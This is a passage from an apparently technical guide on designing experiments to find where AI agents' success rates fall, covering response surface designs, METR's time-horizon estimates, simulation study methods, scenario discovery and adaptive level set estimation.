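The test is also fairly weak. With 100 independent episodes in each of the five cells, the difference has a standard error of about 0.32, so the coefficients of the squared terms would have to sum to about 0.9 for an 80% chance of detection. Curvature in opposite directions along the two factors could cancel out, and even a clear result would not show which factor is responsible. If the simpler model fits badly, JMP's *Central Composite Design*, a guide from a statistics software company, recommends adding axial points. Each of these moves one factor a distance α up or down from the centre and leaves the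 others at their midpoints. With two factors, the axial points are (−α, 0), (α, 0), (0, −α) and (0, α).

The experimenter chooses the distance α. With equal repeats, the common choice is the fourth root of the number of corners, which is 1.41 for two factors and 1.68 for three (Ariuntugs and Maduranga, 2024, *Optimization of Actuarial Neural Networks with Response Surface Methodology*). This makes the design *rotatable*, meaning that the precision of a prediction depends only on its distance from the centre.

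Rotatability is less useful for agents because it assumes equal noise in every cell, while the noise in pass/fail results depends on the success rate. Axial points outside the original range may also be impossible. If the evaluator coded length in plain steps, with a midpoint of 25 and a half-range of 15, the lower axial point in a three-factor design would be a task with −0.2 steps. Stat-Ease's *Central Composite Design* describes the face-centred alternative, which sets α to 1 to keep every point within the original range. With two factors, this design is the 3×3 grid.

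| Factors | Coefficients | Corners | Axial points | Central composite, total cells | Box–Behnken, total cells | Full three-level grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 9 | none | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 15 | 13 | 27 |
| 4 | 15 | 16 | 8 | 25 | 25 | 81 |
| 5 | 21 | 32 | 10 | 43 | 41 | 243 |

With five factors, a resolution V half-fraction of the corners reduces the central composite design from 43 cells to 27, counting one centre cell in each total, and still separates all the product terms. Engineers usually run the centre several times to measure noise. An agent evaluator can measure noise from the many episodes run in every cell, but spreading the centre episodes throughout the experiment can also reveal a change in the model or its provider.

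George Box and Donald Behnken published the main alternative in 1960. Their three-factor design includes all four high and low combinations of each pair of factors, with the third factor at its midpoint, plus the centre point. Each factor has three levels, and no cell is at a corner. According to JMP, this suits experiments where the corners must be avoided, but makes predictions near them less precise.

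A Box–Behnken design omits the corners, where an agent can face all the difficulties at once. If an agent succeeded 90% of the time except when three factors were all high, an evaluator using this design would measure 90% in all 13 cells, and the fitted model would predict 90% at the corner where the agent fails. A central composite design includes that corner. The second-order model has no three-factor term, so it would fit the corner badly, but the evaluator would see the failures.

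Neither design works for a factor without a midpoint, such as whether the state is visible or hidden. The evaluator can instead run the design once at each level of that factor and fit a separate surface for each.

### A worked boundary

Since the centre showed no curvature, and supposing that the axial points agree, the evaluator can drop the squared terms. The four corners then determine the remaining coefficients:

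- β₀ = (3 + 2 + 1 − 4)/4 = 0.5
- β₁ = (−3 − 2 + 1 − 4)/4 = −2
- β₂ = (−3 + 2 − 1 − 4)/4 = −1.5
- β₁₂ = (3 − 2 − 1 − 4)/4 = −1

The fitted surface is

log(P/(1 − P)) = 0.5 − 2x₁ − 1.5x₂ − x₁x₂.

A success probability of 50% means log-odds of zero. Setting the right-hand side to zero and collecting the terms in x₂ gives x₂(1.5 + x₁) = 0.5 − 2x₁, so the boundary is

x₂ = (0.5 − 2x₁)/(1.5 + x₁).

The denominator is positive throughout the tested range, so the boundary is a single curve. To read the threshold in task length for a given number of tools, the evaluator solves for x₁ instead:

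x₁ = (0.5 − 1.5x₂)/(2 + x₂).

With 10 irrelevant tools (x₂ = 0), the threshold is x₁ = 0.25, or about 24 steps. With 20 tools (x₂ = 1), it is x₁ = −0.33, or about 16 steps. With no irrelevant tools (x₂ = −1), the formula gives x₁ = 2, or 80 steps, which is twice the longest task in the experiment. The evaluator should report that the agent's success rate stays above 50% up to 40 steps, where it is 73%, rather than report a threshold of 80 steps.

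The boundary is curved because of the interaction. Each unit of x₁ lowers the log-odds by 2 + x₂, so the same increase in length lowers them three times as much with 20 irrelevant tools as with none.

For another required probability p∗, the log-odds must equal L = log(p∗/(1 − p∗)), and 0.5 − L replaces 0.5 in both formulas. The thresholds in steps are:

| Irrelevant tools | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
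| None | above 40 | 30.6 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 23.8 | 14.7 | below 10 |
| 20 | 15.9 | 11.5 | below 10 |

Almost the whole boundary for 95% reliability lies outside the tested range, so an evaluator who needs that level would have to repeat the experiment with shorter tasks.

### An interval for the threshold

A threshold is a ratio of estimated coefficients, so its uncertainty depends on all of them. Take the case with 10 irrelevant tools, where the log-odds are a + bx with a = 0.5 and b = −2. The threshold is x∗ = (L − a)/b. For any x, the variance of the fitted log-odds is

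V(x) = Var(a) + 2x Cov(a, b) + x² Var(b),

and software reports all three quantities. An error in the height of the curve moves the crossing point sideways by that error divided by the slope, so

standard error of x∗ ≈ √V(x∗) / |b|.

With 100 independent episodes at each of 10, 20 and 40 steps, Var(a) is 0.0235, Var(b) is 0.0487 and the covariance is −0.0085. The results are:

| Required success | Threshold | Standard error of x∗ | 95% interval |
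|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.8 steps | 0.075 | 21.5 to 26.3 |
| 80% | 14.7 steps | 0.10 | 12.8 to 16.9 |
| 95% | 8.6 steps | 0.17 | 6.8 to 10.8 |

The standard error of the threshold is 2.3 times as large at 95% as at 50%, so estimating the 95% threshold as precisely as the 50% one would take about five times as many episodes at the same levels. The standard error is larger because the 95% threshold is farther from the middle of the data, so any error in the slope shifts it more. The interval also assumes that the logistic curve has the right shape, and two curves that agree near 50% can differ widely near 95%.

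A more careful interval contains every x at which L lies within 1.96 standard errors of the fitted log-odds. This interval can be lopsided, and if the slope isn't clearly different from zero, it can extend indefinitely in one direction. That is the correct result when the data don't limit the threshold in that direction. With a second factor, the evaluator repeats the calculation at several values of x₂ to draw a band around the boundary.

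When several episodes share a task, bootstrapping the threshold by task is safer, as described earlier. Some resamples will have no crossing in the tested range. The evaluator should count these as "above" or "below" the range, because discarding them makes the interval too narrow.

### Where episodes are most informative

The information one episode provides about the log-odds of success at its setting is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of success. This product is 0.25 where the agent succeeds half the time, 0.0475 at 95% and about 0.01 at 99%. Episodes at settings where the agent almost always succeeds or almost always fails therefore provide little information about the position of the curve.

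Running every episode exactly at the 50% threshold would, in theory, give the most precise estimate of that threshold. With the 300 episodes above, the standard error of x∗ would fall from 0.075 to 0.058. But the evaluator would have to know the threshold in advance, and couldn't estimate the slope from episodes at a single level.

The standard optimal design for estimating the position and slope together runs half the episodes at the setting where the agent succeeds 82.4% of the time and half at the setting where it succeeds 17.6% of the time. For this agent, those settings are about 14 and 41 steps. Compared with the even split over 10, 20 and 40 steps, this design reduces the variance of the slope estimate by about a fifth and leaves the precision of the 50% threshold almost unchanged.

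These settings also depend on the unknown curve. Suppose the evaluator chose 14 and 41 steps, but the true threshold was 10 steps, with the same slope. The agent would succeed 28% of the time at the shorter length and 2% at the longer one, and the standard error of the threshold would double to 0.15, compared with 0.10 for the even split over three lengths. Unless a pilot has located the threshold well, the evaluator should spread the first episodes over several levels, because the small gain from the optimal design isn't worth the risk.

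### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is a response surface with one factor. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, ran AI agents on 170 tasks, with about eight attempts at each. They timed skilled people on most of the same tasks and fitted

P = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where σ is the logistic function, t is the human completion time, and h and β are estimated separately for each agent. When t equals h, P is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The horizon at any other success rate p is

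h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and they did not think their data were sufficient to measure a 95% horizon confidently.

The formula shows how much a 95% figure would depend on the assumed curve. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. If its 80% horizon was five times shorter, the logistic curve implies 3.6 minutes at 95%. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* considers another shape, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of human time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also draws attention to the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, which the two curves predict differently:

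| Curve | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, with a fivefold gap | 110 min | 22 min | 3.6 min |
| Constant failure rate | 110 min | 35 min | 8 min |

In a March research note, METR (2026) showed that the curve's shape can affect the 50% horizon too. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Changing the data so that the agent succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered its 50% horizon to 9 hours, although its record had only improved. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures on them make it shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The same change nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

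When METR also tried other reasonable curves for this agent, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. A logistic curve with the same slope for every agent predicted held-out tasks best, which suggests that the data can't support a separate slope for each agent. An evaluator with few episodes per cell might do better with a simpler surface.

Fithian and Drew Nguyen kept the common slope but replaced the straight line in log time with a flexible curve shared by all the agents. Their point estimates improved on the straight-line version on all twelve measures of held-out accuracy. They also found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task were all successes or all failures, whereas the straight-line model predicted 60%. METR's intervals allow for this agreement between attempts by resampling groups of similar tasks, then tasks, then attempts.

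Even so, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The upper limit is much farther than the lower one from the 12-hour estimate, even as a ratio, because the task suite had few tasks long enough for the agent to fail. A handful of tasks can also change the estimate itself, which fell to about 7 hours when METR left out the publicly available tasks.

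Human completion time is also measured with error, whereas the experimenter in a factorial design sets the number of steps exactly. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Such errors flatten the curve relating success to length. One rough correction lowered the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

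The threshold is harder to locate for newer agents. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure. Fitting a different curve can't solve this problem, because locating a threshold requires tasks on which the agent often fails.

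### Response surface designs and AI agents

No published study seems to use a central composite or Box–Behnken design to vary an AI agent's environment, at least among preprints from 2025 onward. In the closest work, *A Chromatographic Process Design and Optimization Platform Powered by Large Language Models* (2026), AI agents plan chemistry experiments rather than being tested themselves. One agent generates the design, which can be either type, another writes the code that runs the laboratory hardware, and a third fits polynomial models to the results.

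Researchers have also used response surfaces to tune machine-learning models. Ariuntugs and Maduranga adjusted the settings of a neural network that predicts insurance claims. They tested corner points and a centre point, moved in the direction that reduced the prediction error fastest, and then ran a central composite design around the new location. Tuning every setting took 288 runs and reached an error of 0.245823. Dropping two settings that looked unimportant reduced this to 188 runs and gave almost the same error, 0.245976.

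In their experiment, they also mistakenly treated the training algorithm as a numeric setting, numbering seven algorithms from 0 to 6. This places RMSprop halfway between Adagrad and Nadam, although the order is arbitrary, so a slope or a squared term for that setting has no clear meaning. An agent evaluator could easily make the same mistake by numbering four types of error message from 0 to 3.

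An evaluator can use the same designs but needs a different stopping point. Ariuntugs and Maduranga were looking for the lowest error, so they could move away from poor settings as soon as they found them. An evaluator looking for a boundary has to keep running cells on both sides of it, including many where the agent fails.

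## Designs used in simulation studies

The designs described so far come mostly from farms and factories, where each run is slow and expensive. Computer simulations, for example of supply chains or battles, can have many more factors to vary. Kleijnen, Sanchez and colleagues (2005) note in *A User's Guide to the Brave New World of Designing Simulation Experiments* that physical experiments rarely vary more than about ten factors, whereas one "simple" combat simulator has thousands. A simulation can also test dozens of levels per factor as easily as two. Analysts can look at the first results before choosing the next runs, whereas a farmer has to fix the whole design before the growing season.

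Kleijnen and colleagues name three aims for simulation studies: understanding how a system behaves, finding decisions that work well under many conditions, and comparing particular decisions. An evaluator who wants to know where one agent configuration fails is trying to understand how a system behaves, while a company choosing a harness for unpredictable tasks is looking for a decision that works well under many conditions.

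The choice of design depends on the number of factors and the expected shape of the response. This table simplifies a chart by Kleijnen and colleagues:

| | Simple response, mostly main effects | Complex or unknown response |
|---|---|---|
| Few factors | two-level factorials and fractions | grids with many levels |
| Many factors | sequential bifurcation | Latin hypercubes |

They recommend starting with many factors and then concentrating on the important ones. When little is known about the response, they start with Latin hypercubes, because a simulated system can have abrupt thresholds or be extremely sensitive to tiny changes in its inputs. Billions of runs of a simple combat model showed this sensitivity even though the model contained no randomness. An analyst with only a few runs could have mistaken this sensitivity for noise.

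The order of the runs matters too. Suppose each run takes a day and an analyst plans 30 runs of each of two systems. If the analyst finishes the first system before starting the second, they can't compare the two until day 31, while alternating between them allows a rough comparison after two days. Alternating also suits an agent evaluator who might run out of money or lose access to a model.

### Common random numbers

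A simulator generates chance events from a sequence of numbers that depends on a starting seed. With *common random numbers*, the analyst uses the same seeds in every cell, so that two factory layouts, for example, receive the same customer orders. If results in both cells have variance σ² and correlation ρ, then

variance of the difference = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

A correlation of 0.9 cuts the number of runs needed by a factor of ten. An agent evaluator gets the same advantage from running the same tasks in every cell.

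Results that share a seed are not independent, so the standard errors from ordinary regression can be wrong. Kleijnen and colleagues suggest running the whole design once for each seed, fitting the formula each time, and calculating an interval from each coefficient's spread across seeds. For pass/fail results, the task-by-task differences described earlier also account for this dependence.

For an agent, the seed can fix the contents of the database and the order of the tools, but the language model also samples its text at random. Even if the evaluator turns this sampling off, a hosted model may give different answers to the same input, because its servers process many users' requests together and the grouping can change how the calculations round. One different word can lead to a different action, and the rest of the episode then diverges.

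The agent's consistency on repeated attempts at one task therefore limits the correlation between cells. Common seeds are still worth using, since a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of episodes needed. But running a seed again may not reproduce a failure, so an evaluator needs a full record of every episode.

### Screening hundreds of factors

*Sequential bifurcation* tests factors in groups and splits only the groups that have an effect. The evaluator must know in advance which level of each factor is harder, because otherwise a helpful factor could cancel a harmful one in the same group.

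Suppose there are eight factors in a fixed order, and write y(j) for the success rate when the first j are at their hard levels and the rest at their easy levels. The agent succeeds 90% of the time unless factor 6 is hard, which lowers this to 50%. The evaluator finds:

1. y(0) = 90% and y(8) = 50%, so at least one factor does harm.
2. y(4) = 90%, so factors 1 to 4 look harmless.
3. y(6) = 50%, so factors 7 and 8 add nothing.
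4. y(5) = 90%, so factor 6 is responsible.

The method takes five cells, compared with nine for changing each factor separately from a baseline. The saving is larger for long lists of factors. Kleijnen and colleagues report that in an ecological model with 281 factors, the method found the 15 important ones with 77 cells.

The method can miss a factor that causes failures only in combination with another. If success fell to 20% only when factors 3 and 6 were both hard, y(4) would still be 90%, so the evaluator would discard factor 3 and then attribute the whole drop to factor 6.

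Kleijnen and colleagues' remedy is to double the number of cells. For each cell the evaluator also runs its mirror image, m(j), with the first j factors easy and the rest hard. The effect of factors a to b is then

½{[y(b) − m(b)] − [y(a − 1) − m(a − 1)]}.

For factors 1 to 4, this is ½{(90 − 90) − (90 − 20)} = −35 points, so the evaluator keeps the group. Further splitting gives the correct main effects for factors 3 and 6, −35 points each. The search takes 12 distinct cells. But if failure required factors 2, 4 and 6 together, the mirrored version would find factors 2 and 6 but estimate the effect of factor 4 as zero. The 12-cell Plackett–Burman design already screens up to 11 factors, so bifurcation is mainly useful for longer lists.

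### Latin hypercubes

A *Latin hypercube* with n cells gives every factor n levels and uses each level exactly once. To build one by hand, the evaluator lists the levels of the first factor in order and shuffles the levels of each other factor. Here is one for the database agent with five cells:

| Cell | Task length | Irrelevant tools | Customers sharing the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 4 |
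| 2 | 20 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 2 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 1 |
| 5 | 50 | 5 | 5 |

A full grid with these levels would have 125 cells. The five cells cover each factor's whole range, so the evaluator does not have to guess where in that range the success rate changes.

Shuffling can accidentally make two factors rise and fall together. In this table, task length is uncorrelated with the other two factors, but the number of tools and the number of shared names have a correlation of −0.5, which makes their effects harder to separate. *Nearly orthogonal* Latin hypercubes keep all such correlations close to zero, below 0.03 in the designs that Kleijnen and colleagues describe. Sanchez, Sanchez and Wan (2020), in *Work Smarter, Not Harder*, a conference tutorial, compare run counts for several designs:

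| Factors | Full two-level factorial | Smaller design | Cells in smaller design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | nearly orthogonal Latin hypercube, 17 levels | 17 |
| 29 | 536,870,912 | nearly orthogonal Latin hypercube, 257 levels | 257 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | resolution V fraction, 2 levels | 32,768 |

At one second per run, the 29-factor hypercube takes under five minutes, while the full factorial takes 17 years. But 29 factors have 406 two-factor interactions, and 257 cells are too few to estimate them all at once, so the analyst still has to assume that most are negligible.

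A Latin hypercube suits numerical factors. Rounding its levels to a few whole numbers can reintroduce correlations between factors. A two-level factor such as hidden state needs a separate copy of the design at each level.

### Fitting a metamodel

A *metamodel* is a statistical model that is fitted to a simulation's inputs and outputs and takes much less computation to run than the simulation. One example, the second-order polynomial, uses a single formula for the whole tested range, so it tends to turn an abrupt drop into a gentle slope.

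*Kriging*, also called Gaussian process regression, predicts the response at a new setting x as a weighted sum of the n observed results:

ŷ(x) = w₁(x)y₁ + w₂(x)y₂ + … + wₙ(x)yₙ.

Results from nearby settings usually get more weight. A common version assumes that the responses at settings x and x′ have correlation

exp(−Σⱼ θⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²),

where the analyst estimates θⱼ from the data for each factor j. A large θⱼ means that the response changes quickly along that factor. For a simulator without randomness, the fitted surface passes exactly through every observed result. That would be wrong for pass/fail episodes, so an agent evaluator would instead fit a smooth surface to the log-odds of success and treat each episode as a random outcome. Kriging can follow many hills and valleys, but this version still assumes smoothness and can blur a cliff.

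A *classification tree* tries every factor and every cut-off, chooses the split that best separates successes from failures, and repeats the process within each part. A *regression tree* does the same for a numerical response. Trees represent sudden changes well, but they approximate a diagonal boundary with a series of steps.

Sanchez and colleagues compared these methods on an invented game of capture the flag, in which a team's success depends on its speed and stealth. The true surface had flat areas, gradual slopes and abrupt changes. They fitted each metamodel to the same 65-cell Latin hypercube and plotted the results. The polynomial missed the thresholds, and the tree fitted the diagonals poorly. Kriging and a combination of regression and a tree both came closer to the true surface, although kriging did less well near some edges. This is a single example judged by eye, but an agent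 evaluator could expect similar errors.

### A food convoy with 40 factors

Kleijnen and colleagues work through a simulation of food aid in a city. A convoy with a security escort drives to a distribution site while a lone attacker harasses it and civilians try to follow the trucks. The main response is the number of civilians fed. The 40 factors describe the convoy and its escort (15), the civilians (14) and the attacker (11).

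The first experiment combined 16 Latin hypercubes of 40 cells each. Each of the 640 cells was run 50 times, for a total of 32,000 runs, which took 7.5 hours on a computing cluster. The convoy's own settings made very little difference. The communication distance, which is how close civilians must be to notice the convoy or to pass the news to one another, mattered more. The analysts then treated this distance as a factor the convoy could control by broadcasting its position. The distance also interacted with the age of the information civilians shared. A longer distance raised the number fed when the news was current, but when the news could be old, increasing the distance eventually stopped helping.

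The second experiment varied four decision factors, including the speeds of the convoy and its escort, in a 17-cell Latin hypercube. A separate 33-cell design gave a column to each of seven environmental factors that had seemed important. It also varied another 27 that had seemed unimportant, changing them all together as an eighth factor to check the first result without giving each its own column. Running every combination of the two designs gave 561 cells and, with 50 runs in each, 28,050 runs.

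To find a strategy that worked across environments, they calculated a loss for each cell:

loss = variance of the number fed + (mean number fed − 70)²,

where 70 is the number of civilians seeking food. The best of the 17 strategies had an average loss of 375 and fed 57 people on average. It combined long communication distances with moderately low speeds. Three others had losses below 424, and the rest ranged from 540 to 1,170.

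A regression tree split first on communication distance, with an average loss of 1,158 below a distance of 17 and 576 above it. The tree explained only 29% of the variation in loss. A regression on the decision factors explained 30%, and adding the environmental factors raised this to 62%. Much of the outcome therefore depended on conditions outside the convoy's control. The regression also favoured a slow convoy that broadcast its location. This combination was not among the 17 strategies, so confirming it would require new runs.

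The two experiments used 1,201 cells. A grid of only two factors at 40 levels each would have needed 1,600.

### Scenario discovery

Scenario discovery searches simulation results for simple ranges of conditions that contain most of the failures. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed it to find the circumstances in which a policy would miss its goals, and Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert published an influential account in 2010. Ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, define its two main measures. For a proposed region, or *box*:

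coverage = failures inside the box / all failures

density = failures inside the box / all runs inside the box.

The usual algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM. Suppose the database agent fails in 40 of 200 episodes spread over tasks of 10 to 50 steps and up to 20 irrelevant tools. PRIM starts with a box containing all 200. It then considers removing a thin slice, such as the 10% of episodes with the shortest tasks or the 10% with the fewest tools. If the 20 shortest tasks include no failures, removing them raises the density from 40/200, or 20%, to 40/180, or 22%. If the 20 episodes with the fewest tools include two failures, removing them gives only 38/180, or 21%. PRIM makes the better cut and repeats the process, so the evaluator gets a series of boxes to choose from:

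| Conditions | Episodes | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 40 | 100% | 20% |
| Over 20 steps and over 8 tools | 90 | 36 | 90% | 40% |
| Over 30 steps and over 10 tools | 50 | 34 | 85% | 68% |
| The same, with three or more shared names | 30 | 24 | 60% | 80% |

The third row is probably the most useful warning. It has only two conditions and leaves out only six failures, which are spread over 150 episodes and could be due to chance. Because the algorithm chose the limits to raise the density, the evaluator should check the 68% by running new episodes inside the box. The coverage applies only to the mix of conditions in the experiment. If users rarely give the agent long tasks, most of the failures they see could occur outside the box.

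EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* repeats Bryant and Lempert's analysis of a US renewable energy requirement, using their 882 simulation runs, 89 of which had the outcome of interest. PRIM found a box defined by three conditions: little biomass, an expensive substitute for it, and demand that barely responds to price. The box held 68 of the 89 runs of interest (76% coverage) and 95 runs in total (72% density). PRIM had also proposed a limit on a fourth factor, but the analyst dropped it because it was not statistically significant. A search for a second box to cover the remaining 21 runs of interest found nothing good enough.

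A classification tree on the same data divided the runs into eight boxes. The best two boxes together contain 130 runs, 74 of them of interest (83% coverage and 57% density). They form a step, in which the price of the substitute has to be higher when demand responds more to price. The true boundary may therefore be diagonal.

Ter Horst and colleagues tested whether a tree with slanted splits would handle such boundaries better. They built eight artificial shapes, including a rotated rectangle and a wave, and could blur the edges to imitate random outcomes. Overall, the slanted tree did not outperform PRIM or the ordinary tree, and its rules are harder to explain to users because they add several factors together. A box is useful for warning people about risky conditions, but an evaluator who needs the exact contour at p∗ should also fit a response surface.

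### Covering arrays

Software testers often want to know whether any combination of settings makes a program fail. In a *covering array* of strength two, every combination of levels of any two factors appears in at least one cell. In an array of strength three, the same is true for any three factors.

Ten two-level factors need only six cells for strength two. In the first cell, every factor is low. Each factor is then high in three of the other five cells, with a different set of three for each factor, which uses all ten ways to choose three cells from five. Any two factors are both low in the first cell and both high in at least one other, because two sets of three cells out of five must overlap. Because the sets differ, each factor is also high in some cell where the other is low.

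Six results are too few to estimate ten main effects, and they may not identify the cause of a failure either. Suppose the agent fails only when two particular factors are both high, which happens in just one of the six cells. Fifteen pairs of settings appear only in that cell, so any of them could be responsible. The evaluator can find the cause by reversing each of the ten factors in turn in the failing cell. The agent succeeds again only when the evaluator reverses one of the two responsible factors. Changing one factor at a time from a successful baseline misses joint failures, but it works well from a failing cell unless that cell contains two separate causes.

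The 12-cell Plackett–Burman design for 11 factors is also a covering array of strength three, because any three of its columns contain all eight combinations. An evaluator can use it to rank main effects and to look for failures caused by combinations of up to three conditions.

Each cell needs several episodes when testing an agent, whereas software testers can usually run each cell once because the program either fails or doesn't. If a pair of conditions lowers an agent's success rate from 90% to 20%, ten episodes will usually reveal it, but a drop to 70% could easily go unnoticed. Richard Kuhn and colleagues found in 2004 that failures in the software they studied involved at most six conditions, and usually far fewer, but there is no comparable evidence for AI agents.

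### Using these designs on an agent's budget

An evaluator who copied the convoy study's first experiment would need 32,000 runs. If an agent episode took ten minutes and cost $1, the runs would cost $32,000 and take 53 hours with 100 episodes running at once. At $20 an episode, they would cost $640,000.

The evaluator can keep the 640 cells and give up most of the repeats. The convoy study needed repeats partly because the variance of a numerical response can differ from cell to cell in unknown ways. For pass/fail results on independent tasks, the probability of passing, p, determines the variance, p(1 − p), so one episode in each of 640 cells can be enough to fit a logistic surface. Changing the levels also has to be easy, which means writing the environment so that a program can read the levels from a file and build each cell.

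Even 640 episodes give sparse coverage of failures that depend on several factors at once. If an agent fails only when three factors are all in the top quarter of their ranges, the failing region is 1/64 of the space, and an evenly spread design puts about ten episodes there. If the failure requires four such factors, only two or three episodes fall in the region.

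## Placing new runs near the boundary

Suppose an agent's success rate falls from 95% at 20 steps to 5% at 25 steps. If an evaluator runs 20 episodes at each of ten lengths, from 5 to 50 steps, 160 of the 200 episodes are at lengths where the outcome is nearly certain. Adding a second factor with ten levels makes 100 cells, and the boundary passes through or beside only about 20 of them. At 20 episodes per cell, the other 80 cells take 1,600 episodes.

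The evaluator can't simply run the informative cells, because their location is what the experiment is meant to find. An adaptive experiment gets around this by using early results to choose later runs:

1. Run a coarse design that covers the whole range.
2. Fit a metamodel to the results.
3. Find the setting where the metamodel leaves most doubt about which side of the boundary it is on.
4. Run one or more episodes there and refit the metamodel.
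5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until a stopping rule applies.

### Bisection and staircases

With one factor, the simplest adaptive method is *bisection*. Suppose an agent succeeds on an 8-step task and fails on a 72-step one. The evaluator next tries a 40-step task, the midpoint. If the agent succeeds, the search continues between 40 and 72 steps. If it fails, the search continues between 8 and 40. Six runs narrow the range from 64 steps to one.

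Bisection works if each length has a fixed outcome, but an agent sometimes fails at a length it usually handles. Suppose it succeeds 90% of the time at 40 steps and half the time at 50, but fails the only 40-step episode. Bisection then tries only shorter tasks. The agent will probably succeed at 24, 32, 36, 38 and 39 steps, so the evaluator reports a threshold between 39 and 40, which is ten steps too low even though the range is only one step wide. Running five episodes at each length and using the majority outcome cuts the chance of this mistake at 40 steps from 10% to under 1%.

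A *staircase* can recover from an unlucky failure because it never rules out a range. After each success, the evaluator makes the next task four steps longer, and after each failure, four steps shorter. A failure at 40 steps leads to a 36-step task, and a few successes bring the length back up. With equal steps, the lengths settle around the point where the agent succeeds half the time. For another required probability p∗, the evaluator chooses the step sizes so that

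p∗ × (increase after a success) = (1 − p∗) × (decrease after a failure).

For a target success rate of 80%, the decrease is four times the increase, and for 95% it is 19 times. At 95%, only one episode in 20 fails, so the staircase takes a long time to settle. Each episode should use a new task, because repeating one unusually hard task could keep the staircase too low.

Staircases come from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical stimuli, where researchers use them to find the faintest sound or light a person can detect. *Adaptive nonparametric psychophysics* (Owen, Browder and colleagues, 2021) describes two well-known methods. PEST takes the threshold from the staircase's final step, while QUEST assumes a shape for the success curve and uses it to estimate the threshold. Both work on one factor at a time, so an evaluator with several factors needs a separate staircase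 for every combination of the other factors' levels. Three other factors at five levels each would need 125 staircases, or 3,750 episodes at 30 per staircase, and none would use results from neighbouring staircases.

### Level set estimation

A level set is the set of points where a function has a given value, so the boundary at p∗ is a level set of the success probability. *Level set estimation* locates it with a metamodel that shares information between nearby settings. Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, developed methods for pass/fail outcomes. They use a Gaussian process classifier, which fits a Gaussian process to an unobserved score f(x) and converts the score into a probability:

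P(success | x) = Φ(f(x)).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. The required probability p∗ corresponds to a score γ, which is 0.84 for 80%. After each update, the classifier gives every setting a mean score μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). The probability that the success rate at x is below p∗ is then

π(x) = Φ((γ − μ(x))/σ(x)).

The evaluator could choose the setting where π(x) is closest to one half. But the success rate there might simply be very close to p∗, in which case many more episodes would hardly change the answer. The *straddle* rule, which Bryan and colleagues proposed in 2005, also favours settings with uncertain scores. It chooses the setting with the largest value of

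1.96σ(x) − |μ(x) − γ|.

Here are three hypothetical settings with p∗ = 80%:

| Setting | μ | σ | Probability of being below 80% | Straddle value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the range, tested often | 0.84 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.20 |
| Edge of the range, hardly tested | 1.50 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.91 |
| Easy conditions, tested a little | 2.50 | 0.3 | almost 0% | −1.07 |

The straddle rule chooses the edge, which is reasonable here. But it tends to choose edges too often, because a Gaussian process has data on only one side of an edge and remains uncertain there.

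Letham and colleagues compared it with rules that look one step ahead. For each candidate setting, these rules calculate how the map of passing and failing settings would change after a success and after a failure, and weight each change by the current probability of that outcome. A *local* rule counts only the improvement at the candidate, while a *global* rule adds up the improvement across the whole map.

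Suppose an episode at a corner would lower the chance of misclassifying that corner from 40% to 25%, and lower it by one point at each of five neighbours. An episode in the middle would lower the chance at its own setting only from 40% to 30%, but by two points at each of 20 neighbours. A local rule chooses the corner because it compares only the improvement at the tested setting, 15 points against 10, while a global rule chooses the middle because its total improvement is larger, 50 points against 20. Letham and colleagues derived exact formulas for the updated maps, so choosing the next run with a global rule usually takes less than a second.

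They tested these rules on three artificial problems, with two, six and eight factors, and repeated each test 280 times. The baseline was a Sobol sequence, a list of points that fills a space evenly. With two factors, every adaptive rule beat the baseline, and straddle was among the best. With six and eight factors, straddle and the local rules did no better than the baseline and sometimes much worse. Two global rules did well on all three problems. One minimises the uncertainty of the whole map, and the other maximises the expected change in the size of the region below the threshold. A third global rule, which minimises the expected number of misclassified settings, was less reliable.

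The local rules failed mainly because they kept placing runs near the edges. On the six-factor problem, one local rule placed 99% of its runs near an edge, compared with 80% and 55% for the two best global rules and 47% for the even spread.

Letham and colleagues then tried a more realistic problem. One of them judged 1,000 images that varied in eight ways, and they fitted a model to these answers to simulate answers for the comparison. The global rules again did best, and the even spread again beat the simpler adaptive rules. Letham and colleagues think the even spread did well partly because a boundary can run through the whole space, so locating it requires runs in many places. They recommend including an even spread in every comparison.

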